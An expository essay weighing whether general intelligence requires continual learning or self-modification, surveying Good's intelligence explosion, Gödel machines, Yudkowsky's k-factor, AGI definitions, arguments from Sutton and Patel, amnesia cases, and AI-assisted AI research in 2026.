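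In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than anyone, which people have to build. Good expected this first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but of the later machines he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In this argument, each machine designs another one, and no network changes its own weights.

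Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that does rewrite itself. Its first program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility to maximise, usually the expected sum of all future rewards. The machine replaces its program only after it has proved that

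utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the program as it is

Leaving the program alone keeps open the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't automatically take the first small gain. Its weakness is that it needs a proof before it can make a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine can't make some rewrites that would help, and limited time rules out many more. Nobody knows how to prove that an edit to billions of weights will help, so the self-editing systems of 2026 used test problems instead.

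Schmidhuber's own comparison with earlier work is evidence that general intelligence does not require a system to rewrite itself. Marcus Hutter had already designed general problem solvers with a proof searcher that never rewrites itself. Their speed was optimal by the usual mathematical measure, which ignores constant factors. Self-rewriting could make such solvers faster by removing those constant factors, which may be enormous.

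Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how far such a process would go. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows a number *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. Suppose each unit of improvement enables a system to find *k* further units. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

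which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if *k* is below 1. That is 2 units for a *k* of 0.5 and 10 units for a *k* of 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky defends the explosive case, but also sketches a "fizzle" in which *k* is well below 1. In that scenario, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and it still gains little from working on itself. So even here general intelligence and successful self-improvement can come apart.

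The exception is Yudkowsky's older idea of a seed AI, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code until it reaches or passes the human level. Here self-improvement does come first, but it is only a possible route to general intelligence, not a necessary one. The general-purpose models of 2026 instead got their abilities from gradient descent, in training runs that companies designed and paid for.

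People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and they can't inspect or edit their synapses, the connections between brain cells that roughly correspond to a neural network's weights. They do choose what to practise, so they direct their own improvement to a small degree. Hall points out that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could build another of the same level, but this doesn't imply that machines could improve without limit.

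### What a definition can settle

Some definitions of AGI include memory. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a correction and applying it later without a reminder. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and 0% on memory storage. It received no points for the notes that ChatGPT was already saving about its users.

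This definition requires a score of 100% for AGI. Lasting memory counts for 10% of the score, so a system without it can reach at most 90% and isn't an AGI. A definition that left out memory could classify the same system as an AGI, even though its answers would be exactly the same.

Critics have objected that a tenth of the score is too little weight for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5's ten scores, each out of 10, were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Their ordinary average is 57%, but their geometric average, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero. Raising memory storage from 0 to 1 would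 increase the ordinary average to 58% and the geometric average to about 49%, though these calculations don't show which average better describes GPT-5.

The definition also leaves open where memory should be stored. Two of its sample tasks are to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. An agent with good notes could do both. But Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", because they think these use a lot of computation and won't scale to weeks of experience. They suggest that proper memory "might take the form of" a module that keeps adjusting the weights. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott judge memory storage to be the only one of the ten abilities that still needs a breakthrough, "perhaps in the form of durable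 weight updates".

The list doesn't include self-directed improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately, as a system that carries out all of AI research and development without people, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. The scores on the definition's website are also getting old, and cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### The case for changing the weights

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that chatbots' weights "never change," in response to the interviewer's suggestion that chatbots already learn because they store memories about their users.

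Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis". The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. When it moves, or its surroundings change, it has to learn again. Javed's example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

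This is a good argument for lasting learning, but a weaker one for storing what is learned in the weights. Javed accepts that an agent can keep some of what it learns in its context, but thinks the weights must change as well. Sutton's reason for changing the weights is that training a large language model generates new concepts, and this shouldn't happen just once.

Sutton also thinks that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Part of the cure is to give each weight its own step size, learned from experience, so that most weights hardly move when the network trains on a new example. Let *g* again be the gradient on the new example and *h* the gradient on an old one. With separate step sizes, the old loss after an update is approximately

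old loss − (η₁g₁h₁ + η₂g₂h₂ + …)

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the new loss is *g* = (1, 1), and the gradient of the old loss is *h* = (1, −2). If both step sizes are 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.1. If the second step size is 0.01 instead, the old loss falls by 0.08. The new loss still falls, but by 0.11 instead of 0.2, so the network learns the new example more slowly without getting worse on the old one. The hard part is learning suitable step sizes before knowing which corrections will come. Sutton and Javed would also keep adding units with random weights, which the network could use to form new concepts.

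Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, counts a system as AGI if it can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. At the time, AI companies were paying for specially built exercises to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argues that either models will soon learn such skills on the job, which makes the exercises pointless, or they won't, "which means AGI is not imminent". But the exercises could still be worthwhile in the first case, because it may be cheaper to teach a model browser skills once than to have each copy learn them. Patel grants this, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or one task.

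Patel gives the example of a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody has to build a training program for a human assistant, who learns how the lab prepares its slides one week and some other small skill the next.

The essay from 2025 shows that a useful worker needs lasting learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel further argues that a model must store what it learns in its weights, because a cache that grows with every conversation would become unmanageable and because compressing experience helps people generalise. Patel contrasts most people with the rare few who can recall long tables of random numbers years later but struggle with metaphors and abstractions.

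Patel imagines a series of beginners who each get one attempt at playing the saxophone. The first student writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next reads the notes, makes an attempt and adds to them. Patel thinks none of them will learn to play, however good the notes become. A model that starts every conversation with the same weights and a file of notes is in the same position as a new student reading the notes.

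### What long contexts and notes can do

Several people in the industry expected continual learning to be solved soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that it might be "not as difficult as it seems". His remarks, which Khoja and Hiscott also quote, left the method open. Developers might train a model to learn better from its context, or let it update its weights as it works. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought no special method was needed, because scaling up existing systems would give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it".

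By early December 2026, the big chat products still stored users' corrections as text. Cursor updated its model's weights every few hours, but it used the pooled reactions of many programmers. Whether Douglas was right therefore depends on how satisfying one finds corrections stored as text. Patel had more modestly predicted that some lab would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

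Patel presents a case for long contexts. New employees often need six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context. A job that involves reading and writing 100,000 tokens a day would produce 12.5 million tokens over 125 working days, about twelve times what the flagship Claude models can hold. At Llama 3 70B's 320 KB per token, the cache would take up about 4 TB. Engineers have ways to shrink a cache, and a twelvefold gap might be possible to close. The gap is much wider for work that involves watching things, since Patel estimates that one hour of video uses about a million tokens.

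The alternative is to keep most of the material outside the context and look it up when needed. Linear algebra is the test case in a long-running argument about whether that is enough. People can do a lot of thinking with what they already know, and can picture an object they have never seen by combining familiar ones, but nobody learns linear algebra this way. Each new concept builds on earlier ones, and a student who still has to look up "vector" will not get as far as eigenvalues. The early concepts have to become automatic, which in a person means lasting changes to synapses.

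The reply is that an AI doesn't have to divide processing and memory the way a brain does. When a computer runs a program that learns, only the contents of its memory change, not its processor. Even gradient descent runs on fixed circuits. Similarly, a network with fixed weights could write definitions, theorems and worked examples to a file and read back whatever it needs. If the network is reliable enough, then in principle its fixed weights don't limit what the network and its files together can learn.

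A system that keeps knowledge in external files has to find the right file when it needs it. A mathematician may recognise that a problem about traffic is about eigenvalues without having thought of them beforehand, but a model whose knowledge of eigenvalues is only in a file has to identify them as possibly relevant before it can search for them. The weights and the files can also disagree. If the weights favour 98 and a note gives 108, the model has to find the note and follow it in every conversation. A company could merge the notes into the weights at the next round of training, and many people who defend external memory expect something like this. They would then concede that the weights should change eventually, though on the company's schedule.

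Every leading model learned linear algebra in training, so a useful test now needs a subject the model hardly knows. Google researchers used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written text. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a model that learned the languages one after the other from its context forgot the first when it learned the second. When the researchers gave it feed-forward blocks that update at three different rates, it kept nearly all of the first. This is direct evidence that changing weights can help a model keep what it reads, although the models were small by current standards.

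The experiments on lasting corrections suggest that notes help a model when the lesson can be put into words. Rules about a bank's procedures helped Claude Sonnet 5, but written advice did not help a small model solve puzzles about liars. The small model learned to solve them well once researchers trained it. The puzzles are fairly similar to playing the saxophone, which is hard to learn from written instructions alone.

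Still, the saxophone analogy makes notes look weaker than they are, because Patel's students are beginners who can leave behind only words, while an agent can also leave programs. An agent asked to find macrophages could label a few hundred slides with the biologist's help, train a small image classifier and save it for the next session. The skill would then be in the classifier's weights rather than the agent's, and no engineer would have had to build the training program. This wouldn't work for every small skill in a job, because for some, collecting labelled examples would take longer than doing the task.

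*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares notes and retrieval to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, but it also says that learning from context may only recombine concepts the model already has. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories. These requirements include some of the self-direction in the last of the four claims. But Liu is describing how people learn, and an AI might do the same work in another way.

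### People who cannot form new memories

Transformer's article compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. People with this kind of amnesia provide a rough test of whether intelligence needs lasting memory. The best known is Henry Molaison, who had parts of his brain removed in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. After the surgery, he forgot almost every new experience within minutes, but he could still hold a conversation, and his scores on intelligence tests remained normal.

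Most people would say that Molaison was still generally intelligent, so lasting memory isn't required by the everyday meaning of the term. But he needed care for the rest of his life and could not have learned a new profession. Patel defines AGI by whether a system can do people's jobs, and Molaison could have done almost none of them. People disagree about whether AGI requires lasting memory partly because they disagree about which of these definitions matters.

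His case is much weaker evidence about weights, because his brain could still change. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he got much better at it, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. Practice had made a lasting change in his brain, while a language model's weights don't change at all between training runs. He had also had 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation, which is a little like a model's training.

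A model with a context of 128,000 tokens can take in a 300-page diary at once before every conversation, which no patient with amnesia can do. The comparison with amnesia therefore understates how useful notes are to a model, as does the comparison with the saxophone.

### What the proofs of 2026 can show

A model can make progress on an unfamiliar problem without changing its weights. The system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad did well enough for a gold medal while its models' weights stayed fixed. By their account, the models wrote, checked and revised proofs, and the system passed what it found out about a problem from one attempt to the next as text.

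On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture had been open for more than twenty years, whereas Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

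The proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. Its implications for weights depend on how OpenAI ran the model. If the weights stayed fixed, then learning within a context can reach the frontier of research. If OpenAI kept training the model on its failed attempts at the conjecture, as Hübotter and colleagues did with hard programming problems, then the proof is evidence for changing the weights. We can't tell which happened from the proof alone, because Lean verifies the finished argument but doesn't record how the model found it.

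Sutton would object that mathematics is a special case. In Go, a program can work out exactly where each move leads from the rules, and in mathematics Lean can do the same for each step of a proof. An agent that works with people or machines first has to learn how they react. Patel similarly objects that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same theorem at once, but nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. In such work the model has to learn a lot from very few attempts, often over months. Proofs are therefore strong evidence about learning within a task when a checker responds to every step, but they reveal little about whether a system can do without lasting memory in a job where the result is known only after half a year.

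### AI that builds its successor

AI companies often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that their models help build the next ones by writing code, designing experiments or generating training data. The model doing this work keeps the same weights, so if it gives 98 for 27 × 4, it will keep making that error even after its successor has learned the correct answer. This is much closer to Good's machines that design other machines than to a network that edits itself.

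Even within one company, it is unclear how much this help speeds up progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

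Both statements can be true. If progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out, AI may contribute a great deal yet only keep the pace from falling. The pace may also have changed between the two statements. In Yudkowsky's terms, a steady index is no sign that *k* has reached 1, but either weak returns or strong returns on harder problems could produce a straight line.

This process could produce a general intelligence without any network that changes its own weights, and without handing control to an AI. Weston and Foerster recommend keeping human researchers involved throughout, because they think this would be faster and safer than leaving the AI to improve itself. The process also resembles how people have improved. Hall points out that individual scientists have limited memories and die, while science as a whole keeps advancing. Books serve as external memory, and students succeed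 the scientists who taught them.

Some researchers hope that automated AI researchers will discover how to make AI learn robustly from experience. Patel finds this version of the plan "super implausible" and asks how systems that lack a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. The Unique Games proof weakens this objection, since people had failed at that problem too, and the model that solved it may well have lacked those abilities. But a new learning algorithm is harder to test than a proof. Lean can check a proof line by line, whereas a lab may have to train a large model and use it for months before it knows whether the model keeps learning.
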